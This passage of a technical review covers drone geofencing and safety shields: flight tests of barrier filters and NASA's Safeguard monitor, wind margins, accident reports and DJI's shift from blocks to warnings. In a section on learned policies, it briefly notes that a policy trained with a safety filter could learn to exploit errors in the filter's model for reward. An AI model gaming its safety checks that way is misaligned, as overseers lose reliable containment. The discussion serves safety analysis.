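In the main test, the pilot flew at a vertical barrier and reached 104 km/h. The drone began to brake 15 metres from the barrier, tilted to nearly 90 degrees, and came no closer than 1.7 metres, although the pilot kept trying to fly through the barrier. Stopping from that speed in 13.3 metres requires an average deceleration of about 31 metres per second squared, more than 3 *g*. The parcel drone, which brakes at 3 metres per second squared, would need 139 metres. The short stopping distance therefore depends on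 the racing drone's powerful motors as much as on the filter.

A second test imitated a lost radio link. The pilot stopped sending commands when the drone was 70 metres up, and it fell towards a floor half a metre above the ground. It reached about 60 km/h before the filter restored thrust, and it stopped 1.8 metres above the ground. In simulation the drone had fallen about 10 km/h faster, because the model left out drag.

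Singletary and colleagues say they flew a large number of tests but give no total. They plot four further flights, each with two to four encounters with a barrier, and the drone stayed inside every time. These flights are good evidence that the result is repeatable, but they are too few to estimate a failure rate. The 1.7 metres presumably comes from the drone's own position estimate, which combines satellite positioning with motion sensors. Satellite positioning can easily be wrong by a metre or more, so a legal fence would need an extra margin.

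The filter's calculation took about 0.35 milliseconds on a 10-gram microcontroller and ran 400 times a second, so a small drone can run it onboard. Blending is a disadvantage in narrow airspace, however, because it weakens the whole command, including the part that moves the drone harmlessly along the fence. Singletary and colleagues consider this unimportant for geofencing, and they are right for a large box. In the parcel drone's 60-metre corridor, a slight drift towards one edge could also slow forward flight.

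### A monitor separate from the autopilot

Guardrails works through the aircraft's existing flight controls, so it cannot help if those controls fail. *SAFEGUARD*, by Young, Dill and colleagues, describes a NASA device designed for that case. The device has its own processor and position sensors, and it needs no information from the autopilot during flight. One of its two output wires carries a warning, normally to the autopilot. The other goes to a separate mechanism that ends the flight, for example by cutting power to the motors or opening a parachute.

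Before take-off, the operator loads the legal boundaries as polygons, with one keep-in area and any number of keep-out areas. Safeguard calculates two more boundaries from the drone's motion. The terminate boundary lies a distance ε before the legal one, where ε is the furthest the drone could travel after termination. The warning boundary comes earlier, at a distance that depends on ε and a scale factor greater than 1. Both boundaries move during flight, and a faster drone gets its warning sooner.

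The software uses two methods to decide whether the drone is inside a polygon. Ray casting follows a straight line outward from the drone and counts the edges it crosses, and an odd number means the drone is inside. The winding number counts how many times the polygon's outline goes round the drone, and zero means the drone is outside. Young and colleagues verified the boundary functions with a proof assistant, a program that checks mathematical proofs, which exposed awkward shapes that an ordinary test might have missed. They kept the monitor simple because verifying these functions is a much smaller task than proving anything about an autopilot. Because of that simplicity, Safeguard has no strategy for getting round a zone.

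In one series of flights, the drone repeatedly crossed a keep-in boundary with Safeguard connected to nothing else. Young and colleagues report no false alarms or missed detections, but they do not give the number of crossings.

They then gave an autopilot a flight plan that led along a street at 8 metres per second, straight into a keep-out zone above an intersection. At the first warning the drone stopped and moved back. The autopilot resumed its plan and approached twice more, more slowly each time, and the drone moved back both times. In another flight, the team simulated an autopilot failure by having the autopilot ignore the warning. The terminate signal then made the drone land before it reached the zone.

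In *Testing Enabling Technologies for Safe UAS Urban Operations*, Moore, Balachandran and colleagues report 123 research flights between June 2017 and March 2018, probably including some of the same ones. Many carried Safeguard together with ICAROUS, NASA software that chooses a response to a hazard. ICAROUS could make the drone back away or land, and it could also fly the drone around a zone and return it to its flight plan. On one flight it steered the drone around two keep-out zones on both the outward and return legs. The parcel drone would need this ability at the helipad, because it could not complete its delivery by only backing away.

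In these flights, however, ICAROUS received the terminate signal and commanded the autopilot to land. Although the detection was independent of the autopilot, the landing relied on it, so these tests could not show what would happen if the autopilot failed.

### Cutting the motors

Geuther, Glaab and colleagues (2020), in *Safeguard with Autonomous Navigation Demonstration Technical Closeout Report*, tested the full chain with an explosive wire cutter on the motor supply. They made 48 flights totaling about four hours. In eight flights, the terminate signal only switched on a light or cut a dummy wire. In two others, it cut power to the motors.

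In the first of these tests, the team planned to fly a Tarot X6 drone towards the boundary. Instead, when the operator switched to automatic flight, the drone suddenly climbed, went into an emergency landing and drifted with the wind towards a different side of the area. A safety pilot was trying to regain control when Safeguard cut the motors. The drone fell from about 39 metres, and its estimated landing point was inside the boundary. This is better evidence of Safeguard's independence than a staged failure, because nobody had prepared the system for that malfunction.

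The second drone, a DJI S1000, flew toward the boundary as planned at 4.9 metres per second. It fell from 28.5 metres, travelled about 15 metres horizontally in three seconds, and landed in a net inside the boundary.

Both drones travelled further than a simple falling-object calculation predicts, the first by 6.1 metres and the second by 3.1. Geuther and colleagues attribute the difference to wind, drag and lift from propellers that were still slowing down. For flights at heights up to 30 metres and speeds up to 5 metres per second, in winds of up to 15 knots, they recommend adding a 10-metre buffer to the calculated horizontal distance of 12.4 metres. Even at this low speed, a drone therefore needs a margin of more than 22 metres, before any allowance for position error.

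For the parcel drone the margin would be much larger. From a height of 80 metres at 15 metres per second, it would fall for about 4 seconds and travel 61 metres, ignoring drag and wind, compared with 37.5 metres to brake. The corridor is a worse problem, because Safeguard's check in these tests used the distance to the boundary regardless of the drone's direction. The edges are 30 metres from the corridor's centre line, so the same settings would cut the motors of a drone flying straight and legally along it and drop it on the railway.

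Safeguard also ended a flight if either of its two GPS sources failed or if the two disagreed too much. That makes sense for containment, since a monitor can't enforce a boundary without the drone's position. But the operator would lose a drone with every such fault, so a power cut is better as a last resort behind a shield than as a replacement for one.

### A learned policy in real flight

Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *High-Speed Vision-Based Flight in Clutter with Safety-Shielded Reinforcement Learning*, flew a learned policy with a safety filter on a real quadrotor. The policy takes a depth image and the drone's motion as input and commands thrust and tilt 100 times a second. The system was used to avoid obstacles rather than to stay within airspace boundaries, and its "shield" is the safety filter, which does not use an automaton.

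The filter considers the nearest obstacle point that the camera has detected. With **r** for the position of that point relative to the drone, it calculates

*B* = |**r**|² − *r*<sub>safe</sub>²,

which is positive as long as the drone keeps its safety distance. It then selects the acceleration closest to the policy's own that satisfies

*B*″ + α<sub>1</sub>*B*′ + α<sub>0</sub>*B* ≥ 0,

where *B*′ is the rate of change of *B*, *B*″ is the rate of change of *B*′, and the two α are positive constants. The condition includes *B*″ because acceleration does not affect the distance directly. It changes the speed first.

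In an invented example, a drone is 3 metres from a tree trunk, with a safety distance of 0.5 metres and both constants set to 4. If it approaches at 1 metre per second, the condition lets it accelerate towards the trunk at up to 2.2 metres per second squared. At 5 metres per second, it has to brake at 5.8 metres per second squared or more. The condition doesn't ensure that the motors can brake that hard. The F-16 filter handles this by simulating a backup manoeuvre that already respects the aircraft's limits.

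Zhang and colleagues measured the filter's contribution only in simulation. They flew the same policy with and without the filter through eight unfamiliar scenes, 50 times each, and counted a flight as successful if the drone reached the goal.

| Target speed | Success without filter | Success with filter |
|---|---|---|
| 3 m/s | 84.5% | 88.75% |
| 5 m/s | 94% | 100% |
| 7 m/s | 52.25% | 75% |
| 9 m/s | 37.25% | 47.5% |

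The filter helped at every speed, most of all at 7 metres per second. More than half of the flights at 9 metres per second still failed, so the filter's proof did not prevent failures in the complete system. Zhang and colleagues think many failures at 3 metres per second came from drones getting stuck, partly because the filter suppressed too much of their forward motion.

In the laboratory, the drone made ten real flights at each of three speeds in each of four obstacle courses. Every flight succeeded in the two easier courses. In the two harder ones, the paper reports one failure at 5 metres per second and three at 7. The drone also averaged 7 metres per second through more than 35 metres of forest. These flights show that a learned policy and a filter can work together on real hardware at these speeds, but there were no matching flights with the filter off to measure how many crashes it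 prevented.

### From human pilots to learned policies

The VISTA can fly under the control of an AI pilot, but the Guardrails tests used a human. This makes little difference to the safety proof, which allows commands from any source and mainly requires that small changes in the aircraft's state not cause abrupt changes in the command. Many neural networks satisfy this, although one that chooses among a few fixed moves may not. Safeguard assumes even less about the pilot because it does not receive the commands.

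A pilot's attempt to defeat the filter is still a limited test of the gap between the model and the aircraft, because the pilot had only a few minutes and tried only the manoeuvres he or she could think of. A policy trained with the filter in place could try millions of command sequences, and its training would favour any that gained a little reward by exploiting an error in the model. It might find errors like the load-factor overshoot. A policy trained without the filter could not learn to exploit such errors, but it could still make mistakes that a pilot would not.

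Pilots also adapt to being overruled, because they feel the resistance, understand the reason and turn away. The autopilot in the Safeguard test returned to the same zone twice because its plan had not changed. A learned policy that receives no information about the fence might keep returning until the drone's battery runs low. In the simulated ceiling test, adding a filter to a policy after training kept the drone within the limit but made its tracking more than 40% worse. The flights with human pilots have no comparable figure because the pilots had no delivery to complete.

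The Guardrails team accepted oscillations near the floor so that the pilot would keep some control, and it tuned the backup turn partly by how it felt to pilots. A learned policy is easier to guard in this respect, because a drone with nobody on board needs neither concession and its designer can give the backup full control earlier and more abruptly.

All the limits in these flights were fixed before take-off, and none depended on earlier events. A flight test of an automaton shield would also have to check its timing. Suppose a drone must leave a zone within three one-second steps and takes half a second to respond to a command. A shield that lets it hover until the last step will command the exit too late, unless the abstraction includes the delay.

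## Wind near the boundary

A shield must begin enforcement some distance before the legal boundary, called the margin, because a delayed response lets the drone fly further before it stops and wind can carry it further still. If the margin is too small for the wind, the shield lets the drone cross the boundary even if it blocks the right action at the moment its model predicts.

### The margin for a head-on approach

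Suppose a drone flies straight at a fence with speed *v* and starts to brake *t* seconds after the shield intervenes. The drone can brake at *a*, while the wind accelerates it towards the fence at *d*. The stop has two stages:

1. During the delay, the drone covers *vt* + *dt*²/2 and speeds up to *v* + *dt*.
2. It then slows down at only *a* − *d*, which takes another (*v* + *dt*)²/(2(*a* − *d*)).

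The drone may also be closer to the fence than its sensors indicate, by up to *e*. Together these give

margin = *vt* + *dt*²/2 + (*v* + *dt*)²/(2(*a* − *d*)) + *e*.

A hypothetical drone has *v* = 15 m/s, *t* = 0.3 s, *a* = 5 m/s² and *e* = 3 m. Without wind, its margin is 4.5 + 22.5 + 3 = 30.0 metres. If wind accelerates it toward the fence at 1.5 m/s², the drone reaches 15.45 m/s before it brakes, and the margin grows to about 41.7 metres. On a grid of 10-metre cells, the shield has to keep three cells clear without wind and five with it. A shield computed for still air would start braking at 30 metres and could let this drone overshoot the fence by 11.7 metres.

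| Wind's push *d* (m/s²) | Margin (m) | 10-metre cells |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.0 | 3 |
| 1.5 | 41.7 | 5 |
| 3 | 70.8 | 8 |
| 4 | 138.9 | 14 |
| 4.5 | 275.0 | 28 |
| 5 | no finite margin | none |

The braking term depends on *a* − *d*, so wind increases the required distance much more when a drone's brakes are weak. The parcel drone, which brakes at 3 m/s², needs 45.0 metres in still air and 87.1 metres when wind pushes it at 1.5 m/s².

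Treating *d* as constant is cautious, because the air pushes the drone towards the fence only once its ground speed has fallen below the wind speed. Until then, drag helps it to slow down. The position error *e* is harder to treat cautiously, because a fault can make it far larger than usual. Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB) describes a light-show drone that left its geofence in Durham in March 2025 because vibration had corrupted its position and height estimates. Its motors cut out automatically, and it landed 50 metres beyond a safety area that extended 60 metres around the display.

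### When no margin is wide enough

When *d* equals *a*, the drone cannot slow down while the gust lasts. If such a gust lasts two seconds after the delay, it carries the invented drone another 33 metres before the drone begins to slow. A designer can still calculate a margin for strong gusts by assuming a maximum length as well as a maximum strength, but no margin is enough if the wind does not stop.

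In steady wind, the simplest test compares the wind speed with the drone's top airspeed. A drone stays over one spot by flying into the wind as fast as the wind blows, so if the wind exceeds its top airspeed, it drifts downwind whatever it does. Every state inside a keep-in fence then leads to a violation unless the drone can land first. When a program computes a shield for such wind by solving a game, the backward marking of unsafe states spreads from the downwind edge across the whole area.

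The AAIB investigated such a case in *DJI Matrice M210 Version 1* (2022). The pilot of a police drone flying over Poole in November 2020 had set a maximum distance of 500 metres, which is a circular keep-in geofence. The forecast wind was 10.7 m/s. Shortly after take-off, one of the two batteries disconnected, and the software reduced the drone's maximum tilt from the normal 25 degrees. The recorded tilt stayed below 15 degrees apart from brief spikes. A multirotor holding its height can accelerate sideways at *g* times the tangent of its tilt, so the restriction cut the maximum sideways acceleration *a* from about 4.6 to 2.6 m/s². The manual did not mention the restriction, and the pilot did not know about it.

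Six and a half minutes into the flight, the drone was 552 metres away and drifting backwards at 3.1 m/s, despite flying at nearly 12 m/s through the air against a wind of 14.8 m/s. The return-to-home function came on at 633 metres but could not bring the drone any closer. The radio link failed at 806 metres, and the drone later hit a house while landing. It overshot the boundary by at least 306 metres. According to its manual, the drone could have reached 16.0 m/s at full tilt, which is enough to make headway against the 14.8 m/s wind but not against the recorded peak of 17.4 m/s.

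A shield that relied on the manual's top speed or the forecast wind would have used a wrong value. But the drone's software also estimated the wind during the flight, by comparing the drone's ground speed with the airspeed implied by its tilt and motor speeds. This estimate reached the manufacturer's limit of 12 m/s just over a minute after take-off, more than five minutes before the drone was 552 metres away. The pilot received only a message to fly with caution. A shield could use the same estimate to land the drone as soon as the wind exceeds the value assumed in the model.

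A drone also drifts while it lands. The Poole drone took 72 seconds to make its final descent from about 90 metres. At a drift of 3.1 m/s, it would have travelled 225 metres in that time, or 97 metres at the slower drift of 1.3 m/s recorded lower down. An operator who relies on landing as the last safe action must add this distance to the margin.

A keep-out zone leaves more options, because a drone that cannot hold its position may still be able to steer past the zone. Suppose the parcel drone has a top airspeed of 12 m/s and is directly upwind of the helipad in a 15 m/s wind. It can choose any course within 53 degrees of straight downwind, so it can miss the circle of radius 500 metres around the helipad only if it starts steering at least 500 × 15/12 = 625 metres from the centre. The dangerous region is a wedge on the upwind side, like the triangle of dangerous cells in the wind grid.

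### Drifting, switching and running out of room

A hovering drone corrects its position only after an error occurs, so each gust moves it slightly before it responds. A model in which "hover" always keeps the drone in the same cell is therefore wrong next to a cell edge. Wind usually strengthens with height, so a hover test at take-off may miss larger drift higher up. *Aeryon Skyranger R60, SR9112798* (AAIB, 2019) describes a drone that passed its hover checks at 1.5 metres but began to drift at about 50 metres. The wind was above the manufacturer's limits, and the AAIB found that the position warning and the automatic attempt to return home triggered a software error. The drone then tried to land away from its home position, lost its radio link and hit a tree.

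Repeated switching is another common problem. If the policy keeps flying towards the fence, the shield takes over, moves the drone away and returns control, and the cycle repeats. Wind can sustain this cycle even when the policy only commands a hover, by blowing the drone back towards the fence each time. A minimally interfering shield makes the problem worse because it returns control as soon as a single safe action is available. With ten decisions a second, control could switch several times a second.

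A common remedy for repeated switching is to return control to the learned policy only after the drone has retreated some distance past the point where the shield took over. An automaton can encode this rule with one extra state, "retreating", but the drone then gives up more airspace. The parachute in *Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning* avoids repeated switching because its deployment is irreversible.

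Singletary and colleagues blend the two commands, which avoids abrupt switching. Before they added the retreat from nearby walls, their filter tended to get stuck near the boundary when disturbances were large or the model was wrong, so they had tested it only in simulation. Blending does not remove every oscillation. In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, the F-16 still bobbed near its altitude floor.

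In a corridor, the margins on the two sides can overlap. For the parcel drone in a crosswind that pushes at 1.5 m/s², the head-on margins are 87.1 metres on the downwind side and about 45 metres on the other, in a corridor only 60 metres wide. If the drone flies straight along the corridor with no sideways speed, the same formula gives a downwind margin of only 3.1 metres, nearly all of it position error. If it is sliding sideways at 3 m/s, the margin is 7.9 metres. Coarse cells increase the space lost to these small margins. With three 20-metre cells across the corridor, even a 3.1-metre margin makes both outer cells unsafe and leaves only the middle one.

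A manoeuvre that satisfies one limit can also break another. An aircraft that turns left to avoid another aircraft may cross a fence on that side, and wind towards the fence widens the turn. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) presents a safety filter that enforces both requirements at once, and supports it with a proof and simulations. The paper leaves limits on the control inputs to future work, so the proof may rely on a sharper turn than the aircraft can make. An automaton shield with a correct flight model avoids this problem because its game contains only manoeuvres the aircraft can make.

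### A disturbance bound learned in a canyon

All these calculations need a disturbance bound, the largest effect of wind and other unmodelled forces that the shield allows for. If the bound is too low, the guarantee fails, but if it is too high, the drone can barely fly near a boundary. In a 2026 canyon test by Hadjiloizou and colleagues, a Crazyflie drone learned the bound during flight. The test involved walls, not airspace limits, and their shield has no automaton.

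The shield computes two sets for each action the policy proposes. The forward reachable set contains every state the drone could enter over the next few steps if it took that action, under any disturbance within the bound. The backward reachable set contains every state from which a controller could return the drone to its present state despite any disturbance within the bound. The action passes if the forward set touches no wall and lies entirely inside the backward set. Since the drone starts in a safe state and can always return to its previous state, it remains safe after each action that passes.

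The disturbance bound affects both the forward and backward sets. In a hypothetical example, a drone hovers 20 centimetres from a wall, and the policy commands an acceleration of 1 m/s² towards it for half a second. With disturbances of up to 0.4 m/s² in either direction, the drone moves between 7.5 and 17.5 centimetres, so the forward set stays clear of the wall. With a bound of 0.8 m/s², the range is 2.5 to 22.5 centimetres, so the shield rejects the action. The backward set shrinks as the bound grows, because the controller must use more of its acceleration to cancel the disturbance. This is also why the margin formula contains *a* − *d*.

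Hadjiloizou and colleagues compute the sets quickly enough by representing them as zonotopes, which are symmetrical, flat-faced shapes that take little computation to stretch and add. This requires a linear model of the drone, which is accurate only at small tilt angles.

The drone measures the disturbance as the difference between its actual next state and the state the model predicted. The difference includes modelling errors as well as wind. A regression program uses recent states, commands and disturbances to predict the mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ* of the disturbance over the next few steps. The bound runs from *μ* − 3*σ* to *μ* + 3*σ*. For example, if the program predicts a mean of 0.2 m/s² and a standard deviation of 0.1 m/s², the shield allows for disturbances from −0.1 to 0.5 m/s².

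The disturbance in the canyon came largely from the drone's own airflow, which bounced off the walls and the ground and grew stronger as the canyon narrowed. A motion-capture system measured the drone's position. The policy skipped a training step whenever the shield rejected its action.

The team made five flights with the learned bound and five with a fixed worst-case bound. They divided the canyon into two-centimetre cells and, across the cells the drone visited, averaged the share of actions the shield classified as safe. The average was 24.99% with the fixed bound and 63.1% with the learned bound. Near the narrow end, the shield rejected long runs of actions under the fixed bound, but only scattered actions under the learned bound.

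These figures measure how much freedom the policy had, not how many of the extra permitted actions would have been safe in a stronger disturbance. Hadjiloizou and colleagues conclude that the learned bound did not compromise safety, but five flights are too few to establish a low failure rate. Even if all five were collision-free, the true collision rate could be as high as 45% per flight at 95% confidence.

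### The next gust

Even if the disturbance follows a normal distribution and the program predicts its mean and spread correctly, 0.27% of values fall outside a bound of three standard deviations. At the experiment's 50 steps per second, that is about once every seven seconds for each component of the disturbance. Most of these values would exceed the bound only slightly and for one step, which is usually harmless. Gusts are more dangerous because they push in the same direction for many steps in a row. If the distribution is not normal, up to one value in nine can fall outside the bound.

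The larger problem is that recent data may come from different conditions. Suppose the hypothetical drone that brakes at 5 m/s² has been flying in the shelter of a building and has learned a wind bound of 0.3 m/s². Its margin is 31.7 metres. If it leaves the shelter just as it reaches that distance from a fence, and the wind pushes it at 1.5 m/s², it needs 41.7 metres and can overshoot the fence by 10 metres. The regression program would soon register the gust and widen the bound, but the drone would already be inside its new margin. The earlier safety checks would not help, because they showed only that the drone could return if the wind stayed within the old bound.

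Hadjiloizou and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not cover a person suddenly pushing the drone. They treat gusts as more predictable and suggest that the program could also learn higher-order statistics of the disturbance. In the canyon, the disturbance increased gradually along the route, and the drone's target moved forward only five centimetres at a time, at most once every ten seconds. Learning from recent data works best under these conditions, which do not test how the method handles gusts.

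A fixed bound can also fail if the operator sets it too low, as a bound based on the forecast would have been at Poole. But if the operator chooses a fixed bound with a known wind limit, the drone is guaranteed to stay inside the fence as long as the wind stays below that limit. With a learned bound, the guarantee holds only as long as the wind over the next few seconds resembles the wind over the last few.

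The learned bound matters only where the fixed bound would forbid an action, so its benefit and risk occur in the same places. For a legal boundary, recent data should be able to raise the fixed bound but not lower it. This rule gives up the extra freedom measured in the canyon. An operator who wants that freedom must accept a limit on the probability of a breach, as with a probabilistic shield, and needs gust data to support that probability.

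### Sizing geofences by wind and performance

An operator can use the forecast and the drone's performance to size the margins before take-off, instead of learning the wind in flight. In *Generating Airspace Geofence Boundary Layers in Wind*, Stevens and Atkins add warning and override boundaries to any polygonal geofence. For a drone that can hover, they use the still-air stopping distance *v*²/2*a* on every side and add more distance in one direction for steady wind.

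A fixed-wing drone cannot stop, so it has to turn back. With airspeed *V*, wind speed *W* and turn rate *ω* in radians per second, the furthest it travels downwind during the turn is

(*V*/*ω*) √(1 − *W*²/*V*²) + (*W*/*ω*) arccos(−*W*/*V*).

A drone flying at 20 m/s and turning at half a radian per second needs 40 metres to turn away from the boundary in still air and 76.5 metres in a 10 m/s tailwind. As the wind approaches 20 m/s, the distance rises to only 126 metres. In wind above 20 m/s, the drone drifts backwards even when it faces into the wind, and no distance is enough. An operator who looks only at the calculated margin would get little warning of this limit. In the braking formula, by contrast, the margin grows without bound as *d* approaches *a*. The method also assumes that the drone turns as planned. Sentera's *Geo-Fence Breached*, a drone maker's support page, warns that a gust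 may turn its survey aircraft in the opposite direction and cause a breach near the boundary.

The extra distance belongs where the wind can carry a drone across the fence, which is the upwind side of a keep-out zone or the downwind edge of a keep-in area. Read literally, the published angle convention appears to put it on the opposite side in both cases, so anyone using the method should check the convention before flight.

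Stevens and Atkins tested whether their procedure could construct a valid inner or outer boundary for three million random polygons. They did not simulate flights. The procedure failed more often with larger wind allowances. When a narrow passage joins two larger areas, the procedure may split the fence into two areas with no permitted route between them. A shield that tracks sideways speed might still find a safe way through.

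D'Souza, Ishihara and colleagues, in *Feasibility of Varying Geo-Fence around an Unmanned Aircraft Operation*, calculated the space needed around a planned route. NASA's prototype drone traffic system had used 30 metres for every flight. They used the top speeds of ten multirotors, from 8.9 to 24.6 m/s, and the strongest winds in weather data for two test sites, and assumed each drone needed one second to recover from a disturbance. The calculated distances were 11.6 to 13.7 metres horizontally and 4.0 to 9.1 metres vertically.

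These figures are for a drone that strays from its route, not one that flies towards a geofence. If the fastest drone in the study were heading for the boundary, it would travel 24.6 metres during the assumed one-second recovery, before it began to brake. The wind in the weather data is also constant across each three-kilometre-wide square, which leaves out gusts around individual buildings.

A second method simulated a quadrotor and its controller in the airflow around a building. The drone stayed within 5 metres of its route, even in the turbulent wake, but the controller's equations included the drag from the simulated wind, which a real drone would have to estimate. On a route beside the building, where the wind was strong and sustained, the drone stayed close to its path but arrived almost 120 seconds late. Removing an approximation valid only for small tilt angles cut the delay to about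 two seconds. A shield could therefore enforce deadlines incorrectly even if its model predicts the path well.

*Risk-Based Dynamic Anisotropic Operational Safety Bound for Rotary UAV Traffic Control* proposes a boundary around the drone. The boundary's shape depends on the drone's heading, and its size reflects uncertainty about the weather and the drone's performance. This suits wind better than a boundary that is the same distance from the drone on every side, but the operator needs reliable probabilities for both weather and performance.

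### Where proof, simulation and flight disagree

In *A Geofence Violation Prevention Mechanism for Small UAS*, Balachandran, Narkawicz and colleagues use the formula above without wind, setting *t* to the time between position updates and *e* to two standard deviations of the position error. They used a proof assistant to show that limiting the drone's speed towards the fence prevents a breach, at least when the update time and position error are negligible. In the invented example, this proof covers only the 22.5 metres of still-air braking, leaving out the 19.2 metres of the 41.7-metre margin that come from delay, position error and wind.

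In one simulation, noisy commands imitating a human pilot took a drone into a keep-out zone several times. With the speed limit in force, the same commands caused no breaches. The drone flew slowly around a structure and the simulation did not include wind, so the result shows only that the method works when its assumptions hold.

Simulations that include wind give very different results. D'Souza and colleagues found deviations of less than 5 metres, whereas *Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning* simulates a hexarotor in winds deliberately chosen to push the unprotected drone out of its geofence on about a quarter of flights. Neither result predicts how often a real drone will breach a geofence, because each depends on the wind chosen for the simulation and on how much information the controller had about it.

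The racing drone flown by Singletary and colleagues stopped 0.12 metres from the barrier in simulation and 1.7 metres from it in real flight. The pilot's commands differed from the simulated ones, and the paper reports no wind measurements. The extra distance may have come from a headwind, the pilot's inputs or the position estimate, so it cannot serve as a wind allowance.

The most useful measured errors are the extra 3.1 and 6.1 metres that drones travelled in the Safeguard power cuts, partly because of wind. The Poole drone went more than 300 metres past its limit. These results are consistent if we distinguish winds the drone can overcome from winds it cannot. Errors of several metres are plausible in winds it can overcome, and a larger margin can absorb them. In stronger winds, the overshoot grows for as long as the drone stays in the air, so the shield needs to end the flight above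 a set wind speed. To set that limit for a particular drone, an operator would have to fly it at a virtual fence in measured winds and record where it stops, which none of these studies did.

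## Geofencing by drone manufacturers and autopilots

Drones already in service have simpler geofences, built by the drone's manufacturer or the autopilot's developers. Most compare the drone's position with a stored boundary and react if the drone is on the wrong side. None uses an automaton or winning region. DJI is the world's largest drone manufacturer, according to Hunterbrook's *CHINA’S DJI, WORLD’S LARGEST DRONE MANUFACTURER, NO LONGER BLOCKS FLIGHTS OVER AIRPORTS*. It used to block its drones from flying in some zones, but in most countries they now only warn the pilot. The open-source autopilots PX4 and ArduPilot can still take control at a boundary.

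### How DJI's geofence works

DJI's geofencing system, GEO, starts with a database of zones. The help page *No Fly Zones / Restricted Areas*, from the drone mapping software maker DroneDeploy, lists the four original types. Restricted zones blocked flight, authorization zones blocked it until the pilot unlocked them, and enhanced warning zones and warning zones produced messages.

Early versions of DJI's GEO system used circular zones. In Europe, DJI later replaced them with three-dimensional "bow ties" around runway flight paths and polygons around other sensitive sites. Aircraft fly low mainly off the two ends of a runway, so a bow tie can protect them without restricting drone flights over as much land beside the runway as a circle would.

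Before take-off, the software compares the drone's satellite position with these outlines. Under the old system, a drone inside a restricted zone would not take off. Hunterbrook quotes a description of a drone in a blocked zone being "unable to ascend or descend".

Pilots who wanted to fly where DJI's geofence blocked them needed DJI's permission as well as the aviation authority's. They applied to DJI, waited for a manual review and received an unlocking licence. In the United States, an automated service called LAANC can approve flights near airports instantly. But pilots with official approval still waited hours or days for DJI's unlock code, according to DroneDJ's *DJI’s global drone geofencing update puts pilots in charge* (2025).

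### From blocks to warnings

DJI voluntarily introduced its GEO geofencing system in 2013, with zones around airports. It also voluntarily added more zones in 2015 and 2016, after a drone crash-landed on the White House lawn (Engadget, *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones*, 2025).

The withdrawal began in January 2024. Unmanned Airspace's *DJI updates geospatial zone system, aligns with EASA and national aviation regulations* lists the first ten countries, which include Belgium, Germany, France and the United Kingdom. Estonia, Finland and Luxembourg followed in June 2024, and the remaining EU countries in January 2025.

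On 13 January 2025, DJI's flight apps in the United States replaced the company's own zones with data from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and former restricted zones became enhanced warning zones (DJI, 2025). A pilot who enters one gets an alert but can dismiss it and fly on. The announcement does not mention any change to the altitude limits that DJI also builds into its drones.

On 17 November 2025, DJI (2025) began extending the change to "all remaining international markets", and agricultural drones were to follow from December. It planned to close its unlocking service in early 2026.

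DJI appears to still block some flights in China, its home market. In October 2026 the Chinese technology site IT之家 described a newspaper's test in which an unmodified drone could not take off inside a no-fly zone in Fuzhou. DJI evidently still has the technology to block flights, so the lack of blocks elsewhere is a policy choice.

### Europe since January 2026

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and DJI announced a further step for class-marked drones, which are labelled as meeting the EU's technical requirements. Since January 2026, these drones have taken their zones only from national authorities' official maps, as Unmanned Airspace's *EASA and DJI collaborate to improve awareness* reports. DJI removed its older zone data. Those data had sometimes prevented take-off outside official zones, according to benchmark.pl's *Drony DJI z nową funkcją w Europie. Współpraca z EASA*.

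The joint statement specifies where the zones come from, but not whether any of them can stop a drone. DJI's worldwide change turned every remaining no-fly zone into a warning zone, and DroneDJ reports that these zones no longer prevent take-off. Together, the two announcements imply that no zone in Europe should now block a DJI drone, although neither the company nor the agency says so outright about the official zones.

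The January step does not cover every DJI drone in Europe. EASA allows owners of unmarked drones sold before 2024 to keep flying them indefinitely, within limits that depend on weight. Only DJI's worldwide change removes blocking from these drones.

A drone that takes off without a warning may still be flying illegally. Centrum.cz's *Zelená na mapě DJI neznamená povolený let*, a guide for Czech pilots, advises readers to check the planned height and time of the flight, and to check the whole route on the official map because a zone can begin a few dozen metres from the launch site.

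A learned policy does not take a flight app's messages as input, so a warning zone around the helipad would not change its route. A designer can still load the official map's zones into a shield.

### DJI's case and Schulman's objection

DJI mainly argues that the operator is responsible for a flight. It points out that regulators did not require geofencing in more than a decade and instead chose training, LAANC and Remote ID, a broadcast signal that identifies a drone much as a number plate identifies a car. DJI adds that the old system's airport zones followed an international standard that did not always match the FAA's data, and that manual unlocking delayed public safety agencies on urgent flights.

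The practical objections apply to DJI's old map and its slow unlocking more than to blocking itself. Official data could replace the map, and an official approval could open a zone automatically. In the notation used earlier for the corridor, the drone would enter only if (¬*withdrawn*) S *cleared* held. Keeping the blocks would still have been hard, because DJI would have needed a link to each country's approval system, and an outage could ground a rescue drone. DJI also says GEO was always a tool for education, not enforcement, which is hard to reconcile with a drone that would not take off without a licence.

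Brendan Schulman, DJI's former head of policy, criticised the American change the day after it took effect. Engadget quotes him as saying there was "substantial evidence" that automatic geofencing contributes significantly to aviation safety if it follows a risk-based approach. He expected the largest effect among pilots who know little about airspace restrictions.

His argument is strongest for accidental breaches, because a block stops even a pilot who has not read or understood the warning. Remote ID, which DJI offers as a better alternative, helps the authorities find a pilot, usually after the breach. Engadget notes that owners can switch it off on drones weighing less than 250 grams, so it may be missing when a careless pilot flies a small drone.

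### Looking for evidence in incidents

Neither side supports its claim with figures. DJI says the European change brought "no evidence of increased risk" but gives no incident counts. In the posts as quoted by Engadget, Schulman does not describe the evidence he has in mind.

In a much-discussed accident in January 2025, a small DJI drone hit a firefighting aircraft over Los Angeles, damaging its wing and putting it temporarily out of service. DroneDJ reports that the drone's pilot received 14 days in prison, 30 days of home detention and a fine of $156,000. The collision happened a few days before the blocks were removed in the United States, so their removal cannot have caused it. The collision also doesn't show that the blocks were useless, because we can't tell from one accident how many other flights they prevented.

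Comparing incident counts before and after the change seems more promising, but it requires knowing how much people fly. If reports near airports rise from 200 to 260 a year while drone flights rise by 30%, the risk per flight is the same. (The figures in this example and the next two are invented.) Unmanned Airspace's *JEDA and EASA collaborate “to develop safe and secure UAS market”* quotes the Joint European Drone Associations as saying that Europe lacks a comprehensive overview of drone operations, flight hours and failures. Without such data, nobody can turn European incident counts into rates.

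Serious incidents are also so rare that yearly counts can vary widely by chance. Suppose a country records four near-collisions in the year before the change and eight in the year after. Even if the risk had stayed the same, there would be about a 19% chance of at least eight of the twelve falling in the second year.

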